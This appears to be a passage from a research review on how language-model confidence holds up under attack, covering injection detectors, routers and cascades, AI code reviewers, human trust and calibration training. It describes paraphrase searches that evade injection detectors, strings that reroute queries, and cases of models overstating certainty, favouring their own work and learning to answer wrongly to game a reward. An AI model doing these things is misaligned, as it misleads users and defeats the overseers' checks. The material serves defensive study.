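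A detector can also catch an attack to which it assigns a low probability, if its threshold is low enough. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless direct prompts, then kept it fixed. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 detector, this threshold was 0.004. The detector caught 47 of the 60 harmful instructions, but it also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. When the threshold was reset to flag 1% of these documents, the detector missed 68.3% of the attacks.

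Biswas also reports how certain the detectors were, on average, when they let an attack through. This average was between 0.99 and 1.00 everywhere, but it is less informative than it looks, because a detector misses an attack only when it gives a probability of attack below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.004, the average certainty could not have been lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that most misses were well below the threshold.

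A chat model used as a detector had a similar problem. Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether each text contained an injection and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On hijacking instructions, its AUROC was 0.909, so it usually ranked attacks above harmless texts. But its error on the attacks was 0.992, and it missed 80.5% of them at the fixed threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also found detectors that ranked attacks well but performed poorly when allowed few false alarms.

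### Evidence that confidence is stable

The best evidence on the other side comes from Wang's *MIRROR* benchmark. One experiment compared 320 trials under pressure with 320 matched trials without it, for each of 14 or 15 models (the paper gives both numbers). The pressure took four forms, and the score for each was close to the maximum of 1.

| Pressure | Average robustness score |
|---|---|
| Claim that experts agree on an answer | 0.960 |
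| Claim that most people choose an answer | 0.981 |
| Description of the question as trivially easy | 0.982 |
| Description of the question as extremely hard | 0.963 |

Wang concludes that calibration is robust to such framing. The score, however, does not measure calibration. *MIRROR* records several signs of confidence, including how many points a model bets on its answer, whether it declines to answer and how much it hedges. With $A$ the set of pressures, $C$ the set of signals and $\bar{s}$ the average of a signal on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

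$$\text{ARS} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|C|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{c \in C}\Bigl(1-\bigl|\bar{s}^{\,\text{pressure}}_{a,c}-\bar{s}^{\,\text{clean}}_{a,c}\bigr|\Bigr).$$

This formula doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. A model that switched to wrong answers and bet as much as before would get a perfect 1. The score would also be 1 if the model's bets rose by 30 points on half the questions and fell by 30 on the other half, because the formula uses only the averages.

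Averaging over signals and pressures can hide large changes as well. When told that experts agreed, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 on its bets, which means its average bet moved by 41% of the scale. If there were five signals and four pressures, and the other 19 combinations had perfect scores, the model's overall score would still be 0.98. Its actual overall score was 0.937, the lowest of any model.

The experiment does show that brief, generic remarks changed the signs of confidence only slightly on average in most of these models. That agrees with Obadinma and Zhu's finding that changes to film reviews barely lowered confidence when they were chosen without regard to it. This is weak evidence about adversaries, who would stop using a remark that had no effect.

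### Fixed templates and adaptive attackers

A fixed template is useful for comparing models because all of them face the same text. A failure on the template is real, but an attacker may be able to defeat a model that passes just by changing the wording.

Biswas measured the difference by having a language model write four paraphrases of each of 91 injections and keeping the one the detector rated least suspicious. This search needed no access to the detector's internals. It raised the share of attacks missed by the larger Prompt-Guard-2 detector from 59.3% to 98.9%, and by the third detector, ProtectAI-v2, from 64.8% to 86.8%. But paraphrasing also weakened the attacks, so counting only evasion would have exaggerated the danger. The original injections worked on a small target model 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% and 19.8% for the two sets of paraphrases.

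A model can look fairly robust if it is tested with only one attack template. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, the study of models that choose actions on web pages, each of 1,440 synthetic tasks had a clean page, a page with a comment asserting a false result, and a page with a comment giving the data a false meaning. Jev 1.14, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, chose the attacker's action in 18.9% of cases when the comment asserted a false result and 70.6% when it gave the data a false meaning. At least one of the two comments worked on 78.8% of the tasks.

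### Comparing models with and without attacks

One could test whether ordinary calibration predicts calibration under attack by measuring both in many models and correlating them, but no published study appears to have done this for language models. *Too Fast to Doubt?* comes close, because it reports both calibration errors for the same models and tasks. Confidence in that paper is the probability the model returns for its chosen action.

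| | Clean pages: accuracy | ECE | False result: accuracy | ECE | False meaning: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% | 0.017 | 80.5% | 0.069 | 27.2% | 0.528 |
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% | 0.022 | 36.8% | 0.472 | 36.6% | 0.411 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6% | 0.033 | 43.0% | 0.469 | 40.4% | 0.386 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 79.0% | 0.034 | 33.8% | 0.457 | 45.0% | 0.118 |

The model with the best calibration on clean pages had the lowest ECE under attack when the comment gave false results, but the highest when it gave false meanings. With false meanings, the order of the four models was exactly reversed. Luna Decisions had the lowest ECE in that case because its average confidence fell from 76.6% to 54.8% as its accuracy dropped. False results worked better on hard tasks, where the model could not easily check them, and false meanings worked better on easy tasks, where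 it could reliably calculate the wrong answer from the altered data.

These results show that good calibration on ordinary tests does not guarantee good calibration under attack. They don't rule it out as a predictor, because they cover only four models, all with nearly the same low ECE on clean pages. A model with poor ordinary calibration might have done even worse under attack.

Hu and Su also held ordinary calibration constant, but deliberately, by giving each model its own cut-off so that every model had about 90% coverage when it answered alone. When the six invented participants agreed on a wrong answer, coverage stayed at 90% for Gemma 2 9B but fell to 74% for Mistral 7B, 72% for Llama 3.1 8B and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma and Qwen had given the right answer nearly the same average probability before the pressure, but it then fell by 0.15 in Gemma and 0.75 in Qwen.

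They then used rank correlations across six models to look for measurements that would predict these differences. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the exact reverse of the other.

| Measurement | Correlation with coverage under pressure: two question sets | Seven task types |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the right answer, no pressure | −0.20 | +0.37 |
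| Accuracy, no pressure | −0.20 | +0.37 |
| Share of answers changed under pressure | −0.89 | −0.71 |

Neither measurement taken without pressure consistently predicted results under pressure, and neither measures calibration. The share of answers that changed was a much better predictor, but measuring it requires applying the pressure. Measuring it on one type of task may still reduce the testing needed on others, since it ranked the models in the right direction on another type in 35 of 42 combinations. But all 42 combinations use the same six models, several of them from the Qwen family, so they amount to much less than 42 independent tests. The results are also for coverage rather than ECE, and for token probability rather than stated confidence.

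Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, ran matched tests of stated confidence on six OpenAI models. The models searched an invented web of 15,476 articles to answer 587 questions that GPT-5 could not reliably answer from memory. In half the runs, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search results. The table gives the accuracy of the four models that could do the task reasonably often.

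| | Ordinary search | False article at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Stated confidence stayed high as accuracy fell, so both ECE and the Brier score became much worse. The models made little extra effort to check the claim. GPT-5 used 6.61 searches and page views per question, compared with 6.45 without the false article. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the correct answers could still be found. The models ranked in the same order by accuracy with and without the article, which suggests that ordinary tests may predict some aspects of performance under attack. Shah and Ozgur did not examine whether the same holds for calibration.

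In the tests by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues described earlier, Gemma 3 12B's confidence was almost ideal without advice but about 30 points too low after an adviser disagreed. There may therefore be no single ranking of models by calibration under attack, because a model that resists one kind of pressure can be vulnerable to another.

Wang found that, after controlling for accuracy, the size of a model's "MIRROR gap" did not predict how often it went ahead and failed on tasks in its weak subjects (partial correlation −0.044, p = 0.56). This result is only loosely relevant because the tasks contained no attack and the gap compares a model's accuracy when it places a bet with its accuracy when it answers freely.

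Research on image classifiers gives a reason to distrust correlations from a handful of models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced an earlier correlation of 0.65 between resistance to adversarial changes and resistance to ordinary image corruption in models similar to the original study's, but the correlation disappeared in a broad collection of models. Earlier work had also found that training against attacks improves calibration, and that result reversed.

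### What an adequate test would report

A test of calibration under attack needs several versions of each question, so that any difference in calibration comes from the added text and not from harder questions.

| Version of the question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Plain | Gives the ordinary calibration of the model |
| With harmless text of similar length and style | Separates the effect of the attack from that of clutter |
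| With good evidence | Checks that the model can still change its mind |
| With a fixed attack | Allows comparison between models |
| With an attack adapted to the model | Comes closer to the worst case |

The harmless text has to resemble the attack in style as well as length. ProtectAI-v2 gave an injection an attack probability of 0.007 when Biswas surrounded it with 600 characters of coherent, harmless writing, and 0.600 when he used meaningless filler of the same length.

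For each version, the report should give accuracy, average confidence and ECE separately. If it also gives a pooled figure, it should state the share of attacked inputs so that readers can recalculate the figure for the share they expect. Accuracy is essential because it affects comparisons of calibration scores. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) found that controlling for accuracy often reversed the ranking of two models by ECE. In comparisons of larger and smaller models on stated confidence, this happened in up to 53% of cases. Attacks make the problem worse because they change accuracy by different amounts in different models.

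The report should also include discrimination, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues showed that an attack can reverse it without changing any answers. AUROC alone is not enough, since the Qwen detector ranked attacks well but gave nearly all of them a probability close to zero.

Testing the same tasks with and without an attack also lets us count how many right answers become confident errors, which separate averages for the two conditions would not show. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Jev 1.13 chose the right action on 1,365 clean pages. When the pages included a comment with a false result, it chose wrongly on 838 of those tasks, with at least 80% confidence on 631 of the 838.

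For adaptive attacks, the number of attempts matters as much as the success rate, because almost any system looks safer against one attempt than against a thousand. The attacker should be free to choose the questions as well as the wording, and should try to both raise and lower confidence. The researchers would also have to check that each altered question still has the same right answer.

Small samples can make the results unreliable. Hu and Su found that coverage under pressure averaged 47.4% in the tenth of questions just above their cut-off, with a standard deviation of 21 points across different splits of the data. Random variation in sparsely filled bins also adds to ECE, so a small set of attacked questions will tend to look worse calibrated than it is.

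A study of the predictive question would also need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between ordinary and attacked ECE, and more if many came from the same family. Measuring calibration is simple. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, standard calibration scores require only a confidence figure and a correctness label for each answer, which most benchmarks can already provide. Running the extra versions of each question and searching for attacks against each model would take more work.

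## How people and automated checks that rely on confidence can be misled

A wrong confidence figure does harm when a person or a program acts on it. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which an AI agent acts on answers whose confidence is above a review threshold and sends the rest to people. Checking every answer would limit the agent to the speed of its reviewers.

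*LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that helps prepare quotes for business customers, uses several confidence thresholds. A small model picks from fixed options, and its choice stands if the token probability meets the threshold, which is 0.739 for one question and 0.619 for another. Otherwise a slower model reasons about the case, and if its probability is below 0.997, a salesperson decides. The developers chose the lowest thresholds that kept errors among accepted decisions to 10% on a validation set. A drop in the slower model's probability from 0.999 to 0.99 would barely affect a calibration score but would send the decision to a salesperson.

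Confidence can also determine what an agent does next. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) estimates confidence in each call an agent makes to an outside tool. Accepting only the more confident half of the calls raised their accuracy by 5 points on one benchmark and 16 on another. In a second design, the agent reads the score and chooses its next step with no person involved. This raised its success rate on a command-line benchmark from 39.9% to 51.8%, but a false score could steer the agent.

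Commercial services use similar scores to save money. Sun, Chen and Li (2026) cite two examples in *When Efficiency Backfires*. In Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, a language model chooses between small models and GPT-5. The open-source tool Cascadeflow tries a cheap model first and turns to a stronger one if the answer looks poor.

### What an attack does to a review threshold

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and sends those with confidence below 90% to reviewers, who correct every error they see. The 800 answers at or above the threshold contain 40 errors, and the 200 sent to reviewers contain 80.

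*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best threshold from two costs. If a review costs $c_\ell$ and an unreviewed error costs $c_w$, acting on an answer that has probability $p$ of being right has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$. Review is cheaper when this exceeds $c_\ell$, so for calibrated confidence the best threshold is

$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

A threshold of 90% is therefore right when one error is as bad as ten reviews. The last column uses this ratio and is measured in units of one review.

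| | Accepted without review | Errors among them | Sent to review | Errors among them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 800 | 40 | 200 | 80 | 600 |
| Attack lifts 40 errors over the threshold | 840 | 80 | 160 | 40 | 960 |
| Attack pushes 400 right answers below it | 400 | 40 | 600 | 80 | 1,000 |

The first attack doubles the number of unreviewed errors, but the operator may think the system has improved, because reviewers have less work and find half as many errors. The second attack triples the review load, which lowers the share of errors in the queue from 40% to 13%. If the reviewers still have time for only 200 answers and pick them at random, they will find about 27 of the 80 errors.

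The two attacks do similar total harm, but the first changes the confidence of 40 answers, compared with 400 for the second. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer does nine times as much harm here as lowering the confidence of a right one.

Where decisions depend on a confidence threshold, small changes in score can also matter. Meyer and colleagues found that equivalent ways of asking for confidence in a fixed answer could change the score enough to alter the decision. If an operator discovers that an attack has lowered every score by ten points, lowering the threshold by ten points restores the original decisions. Changing the threshold can't undo the first attack in the table, because the wrong answers whose confidence that attack raised now score the same as right answers.

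### Attacks on model routing

A router estimates how hard a question is and sends it to a cheap or an expensive model. A cascade tries the cheap model first and calls the expensive one if the answer looks doubtful. *RerouteGuard* (2026) lists three possible aims of an attack on routing: to raise the operator's costs, to lower the quality of the answers, or to reach a model with weaker safeguards.

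The attacker may also be a customer who wants better service. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) consider an application that charges less per question than its strongest model costs to run. It is profitable only if most questions go to the cheap model. They found short strings of text that made routers, including some commercial ones whose workings they could not see, send almost any question to the strong model. Telling the router that a question was complex did not work well. An attacker could also make the strings probable enough to pass a perplexity filter, so the researchers suggest looking for users whose questions go to the strong model unusually often.

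In a cascade, the same customer would try to make the cheap model look unsure. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about images by adding a patterned border that left the picture visible. The researchers optimised one border per model and dataset, then used it on new questions. The attack needs access to the internals of the cheap model or a closely related model, but not to the cascade's threshold or its measure of confidence. The table shows average confidence on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, without and with the border.

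| Measure of confidence | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Geometric mean over the whole response | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
| Word overlap among five samples | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

At most threshold settings, nearly all the questions went to the strong model. In a Gemma cascade designed to pass on 10% of questions, accuracy on MMMU rose from 40.2% to 55.1%. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in the computing bill. Blurring the image had little effect on routing, so the optimised pattern caused the change, not poor image quality in general.

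Sun and colleagues attacked text cascades in which a separate small model judges whether the cheap model's answer is good enough. They added text that made the cheap model answer wrongly and the judge accept the wrong answers. In one test with full access to both small models, the judge's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 18.0%, far worse than chance, and the cascade's accuracy fell from 78% to 21%. The strong model alone would have scored 63% on the same altered questions, but the cascade sent it too few of them.

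For a cascade of two models, the difference in error rate between the cascade and the strong model alone is

$$P(\text{accept})\,\bigl[P(\text{cheap wrong} \mid \text{accept}) - P(\text{strong wrong} \mid \text{accept})\bigr],$$

where "accept" means that the cheap model's answer stands. An attack can increase the difference by getting more of the cheap model's answers accepted or by making those answers worse. Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade has a higher error rate than its strong model even without an attack, provided the strong model is the better one on the accepted questions. That condition did not hold in the test above, where the cascade scored 78% before the attack and the strong model 76%. Under attack, the cascade fell 42 points behind.

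Some of the effect carried over to models the researchers had not optimised against. Text developed on open models lowered the accuracy of three cascades of commercial models from 91–94% to 74–76%.

### Agents and AI reviewers that judge finished work

Unlike a model answering a question, an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can check the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate whether an agent built on the same model would succeed at a programming task. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes to several files of real software. The models gave estimates before the work began, at three points during it, and after reading the finished code. None of the tasks included an attack.

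In another version, the reviewer was told to look for faults before giving an estimate. Each cell with an arrow shows the result of the ordinary review, then the result of the fault-finding review.

| | Tasks solved | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% → 61% | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% → 62% | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
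| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% → 47% | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

All the reviewers were badly overconfident, and in ordinary review their confidence estimates barely distinguished working code from faulty code. An automatic check that accepted code at 70% confidence would have let through 72% of the failures. With fault-finding reviewers, that share fell to 45%.

Simply lowering all estimates would reduce an overconfident reviewer's expected calibration error (ECE), so Kaddour and colleagues measured how much fault-finding lowered estimates for successes and failures separately. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, a nearly uniform shift. Applying Platt scaling to the ordinary estimates reduced ECE to 0.01, much lower than fault-finding did.

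For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failures than on successes, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. That would make the estimates better at separating failures from successes, but with only 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Fault-finding also more than doubled the cost per task, from $0.23 to $0.52.

Even the improved estimates had worse Brier scores than a constant would have. Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would have given scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 for the fault-finding reviewers. However, a constant would not help the operator choose which code to check, and the operator would need to know the success rate in advance.

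An agent's confidence estimates during a task would be a poor guide to whether it should continue. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have stopped many runs that went on to succeed.

A system might instead give an AI judge's verdict more weight when other judges agree. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Judges can also favour particular models' work. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini rated GPT's code above its own.

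### How stated certainty changes what people believe

People often see only the text of a model's answer and have to infer the model's confidence from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking 301 participants to read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia questions.

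| | AUROC of token-based confidence | AUROC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal measures separated right answers from wrong ones much better than participants could. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Part of that overestimate may come from how the researchers selected the questions. They chose similar numbers at each level of model confidence, and the models were right only about half the time on this set, less often than participants might reasonably expect.

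The researchers then varied how the answers expressed confidence. Participants trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An attacker who can change the wording or length of an answer can therefore change how much people believe it.

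Participants' estimates became more accurate when the wording matched the model's token-based confidence, though the researchers simulated this by selecting responses whose wording already matched. Participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model's, and participants gave the same answer as the model in 82% of multiple-choice responses.

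Even without an adversary, a model's ordinary wording is a weak guide to its confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how well the decisiveness of a model's language tracks the consistency of its answers across repeated samples. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 is perfect.

In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants made decisions with advice from an AI system that had high or low certainty. They rated their confidence in their own decisions about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the system was more certain. Whether the advice was right made a smaller difference, about 0.14 points, and both effects were small.

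People's confidence in their own answers also affects how often they defer to an AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which people had first given a different answer from the AI's. Those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, and those most confident switched 35.9% of the time. These cases came from only 27 people, but they suggest that false certainty would be most persuasive to people who are least able to check it.

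Showing users where a model is uncertain doesn't necessarily stop them from being misled. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with 400 people that tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the system or wrongly ignoring it.

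### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An attacker may not need to change a confidence figure if an explanation can make a wrong answer look reliable. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI answer and an explanation written by Llama 3.3 70B. Ten answers were right and thirty were wrong. The explanations varied in their reasoning, evidence, tone and format, and the researchers removed those that an AI judge rated least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

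| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |

The main finding, in the first row, is that participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones when they said they had relied on the explanation, which they did about 65% of the time. Across all trials, they rated right answers about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. However, they trusted wrong answers more than right ones on medical and business questions, and on hard questions generally.

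The experiment shows that people often can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. It provides less evidence about how much a persuasive style adds to the problem, because it mainly compares right and wrong answers explained in the same styles. A test of style alone would compare the same wrong answer with a plain explanation and with a persuasive one.

Fan and colleagues rank the styles and find that the most trusted wrong answers combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact ranking is uncertain because each of the 126 style combinations had only about 49 ratings of wrong answers, so some would rank highest by chance. Participants also had no stake in the answers, and the study measured the trust they reported, not how they would have acted.

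### When the model misreports its own certainty

A model could also mislead people by stating more confidence in an answer than its own assessment supports. Testing for this requires at least two measures of the model's confidence. Asad and colleagues obtained two by asking separately about an answer's truth (belief) and about how firmly the model could defend it (commitment).

When three open models were instructed to give false answers, their belief that the answers were true was very low, but their commitment, or how firmly they stood by the answers, ranged from 0.21 to 0.52 across three benchmarks. When Qwen3-32B was also told to give the highest confidence it could justify, its commitment on one benchmark rose from 0.44 to 0.85, but its belief stayed below 0.1. A user who asked how firmly the model stood by its answer would have been misled, although asking whether the answer was true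 would have given a warning.

When annotators compared two deceptive answers without seeing their commitment scores, in 78% of cases they were more likely to follow the one with the higher score. Something other than commitment may have persuaded them, because the answers also differed in other ways.

Models sometimes misled users without being told to. On a benchmark of conflicting motives and outside pressure, GPT-5-Nano read Qwen3-32B's reasoning and classified 47% of Qwen's responses as deceptive. Low belief identified these responses with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for low commitment. Some of the 0.88 could reflect an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because GPT-5-Nano also saw the correct answers and rarely flagged a response that agreed with them.

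In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), four families of open models stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36. A check that reviews only answers below a confidence threshold would therefore pass fabrications more often than correct answers. The models may not have recognised the fabrications as false, so their high confidence is not in itself evidence of misreporting. A gap between stated confidence and token probability is equally hard to interpret, because *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found only a weak relation between the two across 30 models.

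The best evidence that a model lies about its confidence would be if it stated high belief in an answer, then rated the same answer as probably false once it had no reason to mislead. Asad and colleagues came close to testing this by showing models their earlier answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions. Average belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for answers that GPT-5-Nano had flagged as deceptive even though the instructions had not asked for falsehoods, and 0.77 to 0.81 for the others. But in most cases the models had already reported lower belief in the flagged answers the first time, so the experiments are clearer evidence that models defend claims they rate as doubtful than that they lie about the ratings.

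## Defences: recalibration, training and other measures of confidence

Researchers have tested most methods for improving a model's calibration only on ordinary benchmarks, and calibration there is a poor guide to calibration under attack. Some defences have failed when tested under attack. Obadinma and Zhu, for instance, found that most of the filters and rewriting methods they tried against attacks on stated confidence were ineffective or made matters worse. Other defences should therefore be judged mainly by whether they have been tested under pressure.

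### One correction for every input

Temperature scaling applies one constant, chosen on held-out questions, to every input. Suppose a model answers every yes-or-no question with 90% confidence. It is right on 90% of ordinary questions but only 30% of those to which an attacker has added a false statement. The table shows three ways to correct that confidence.

| | Accuracy | Correction fitted on ordinary questions | Correction fitted on a mixture with 10% attacked | Separate corrections |
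|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 90% | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| Attacked questions | 30% | 90% | 84% | 30% |

On ordinary questions the model is already calibrated, so the best temperature is 1, which changes nothing. On the mixture of ordinary and attacked questions, overall accuracy is 84%, and a temperature of about 1.33 lowers the confidence in every answer to 84%. The pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is then zero, but the model is 54 points overconfident on the attacked questions and slightly underconfident on the rest. Any correction that uses only the confidence figure has this limit, because the figure is the same for both kinds of question.

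Temperature scaling keeps the options in the same order, as *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes, so it cannot restore a right answer that the attack displaced. With two options, it also cannot lower the leading one below 50%, so reaching the 30% in the last column would require a more flexible method, such as a separate Platt curve. Even without an attack, good calibration requires a different temperature for each dataset, according to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026).

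A single temperature can be enough when a disturbance barely changes the relation between confidence and accuracy. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, of 4 to 32 billion parameters, on French questions with apostrophes and accents removed or random typing errors added. Even with the heavier edits, accuracy fell by less than 2 points and ECE changed by less than 1 point in every model, and temperatures fitted on the original questions still worked well on the altered ones. But the edits were random, and an attacker would look for changes that do more damage.

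### Corrections that depend on the input

A correction can treat attacked inputs differently only if it has some information about them. SyRoUP, the method of Sicilia and colleagues, uses information about the kind of suggestion the user made. *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on self-improving language models (not the image-classifier study of the same name), uses a small neural network to estimate a suitable temperature for each new question. The network learns from questions with known answers, so it can give an attacked question a suitable temperature only if it has trained on similar questions.

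MTCal, a correction by Zhang and colleagues, has been tested under persuasion. It is a small network that takes the language model's final internal state, averaged over the input tokens, and returns a confidence figure. To train it, the researchers sorted the answers at each turn of a conversation into bins by token probability and used the share of correct answers in each bin as the target for every answer in it. They did not change the language model itself.

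The table gives the average ECE over three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B) and three question sets. "SC" is the paper's abbreviation, probably for self-consistency (agreement among samples).

| | Before persuasion | After one persuasive message |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.173 | 0.281 |
| SC | 0.256 | 0.293 |
| P(True) | 0.276 | 0.339 |
| Stated confidence | 0.295 | 0.403 |
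| MTCal | 0.058 | 0.045 |

MTCal stayed calibrated after persuasion, while every other measure got worse on average. Its advantage in Brier score was smaller, at 0.194 against 0.253 for token probability. Always stating the model's average accuracy would score 0.25 at worst, so MTCal's confidence may be much better at matching average accuracy than at picking out the wrong answers. MTCal also requires access to the model's internals. Because it learned from persuasive conversations, a different kind of pressure might put it in the same position as a temperature fitted on clean questions.

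Zhang and colleagues also used MTCal in ConfChat, a method for choosing the model's words. ConfChat scores each candidate token by a weighted average of its probability and MTCal's confidence, and after the first turn it also includes the candidates from that turn. This improved accuracy in persuasive conversations. Giving weight to the first answer could make a model slower to accept a valid correction, so the method also needs testing in conversations where the user presents good evidence.

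### Certified limits on confidence

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack, known or unknown, up to a certain size. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, derived such guarantees for the calibration of image classifiers. They first showed that very small changes to photographs raised one classifier's calibration error from 0.037 to 0.472 without changing any of its predictions.

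Their method assumes that no change to an image up to size $R$ can alter the classifier's prediction or move its confidence outside a known lower limit $l_i$ and upper limit $u_i$. Gaussian smoothing can guarantee both conditions by adding random noise to many copies of the image and combining the classifier's outputs. The experiments used 100,000 noisy samples.

The worst case for the Brier score is then simple. The attacker lowers confidence as far as possible on right predictions and raises it as far as possible on wrong ones:

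$$\text{Brier}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_i^2\Bigr].$$

Suppose a classifier has 90% confidence in a correct prediction on one image and 60% confidence in a wrong prediction on another. Under attack, the first confidence can fall no lower than 80%, and the second can rise no higher than 75%. The classifier's Brier score on these two images is 0.185 without an attack and at most 0.301 with one.

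The worst ECE is harder to find, because changing a confidence figure can also move it into another bin. Emde and colleagues search for the worst ECE numerically, but the search may miss it, so their ECE limit is approximate rather than strictly guaranteed.

The limits are also loose for larger attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, ordinary training against attacks gave a worst-case ECE of 0.109 at the smallest attack radius in the main comparison and 0.564 at the largest. Training against attacks on calibration reduced these to 0.100 and 0.471. At the largest radius, the classifiers were certifiably right on only 35% to 38% of pictures. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, that training made little difference.

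These guarantees would be hard to extend to a chatbot. The size of a change is easier to define for an image than for text, where adding "not" can reverse a sentence and a long paragraph may add nothing. A persuasive user can write as much as they like. The guarantee also requires the answer to stay the same, whereas persuasion usually aims to change it.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to state accurate confidence in the first place. Instead of rewarding only right answers, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to the reward. If the model gives an answer with stated confidence $q$, and $y$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is

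$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 90% or 50% earns 0.45, and stating 100% earns 0.40. Stating the true chance $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

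The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier score alone, giving the 70% answer with honest confidence would earn −0.21 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that if a weight $k$ multiplies the Brier term, the reward avoids this problem only when $k$ is at most 1. With $k=2$, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, on average, so the model would still do better to answer wrongly on purpose and earn 0. In their experiments, models learned to do this on some questions when the reward allowed it.

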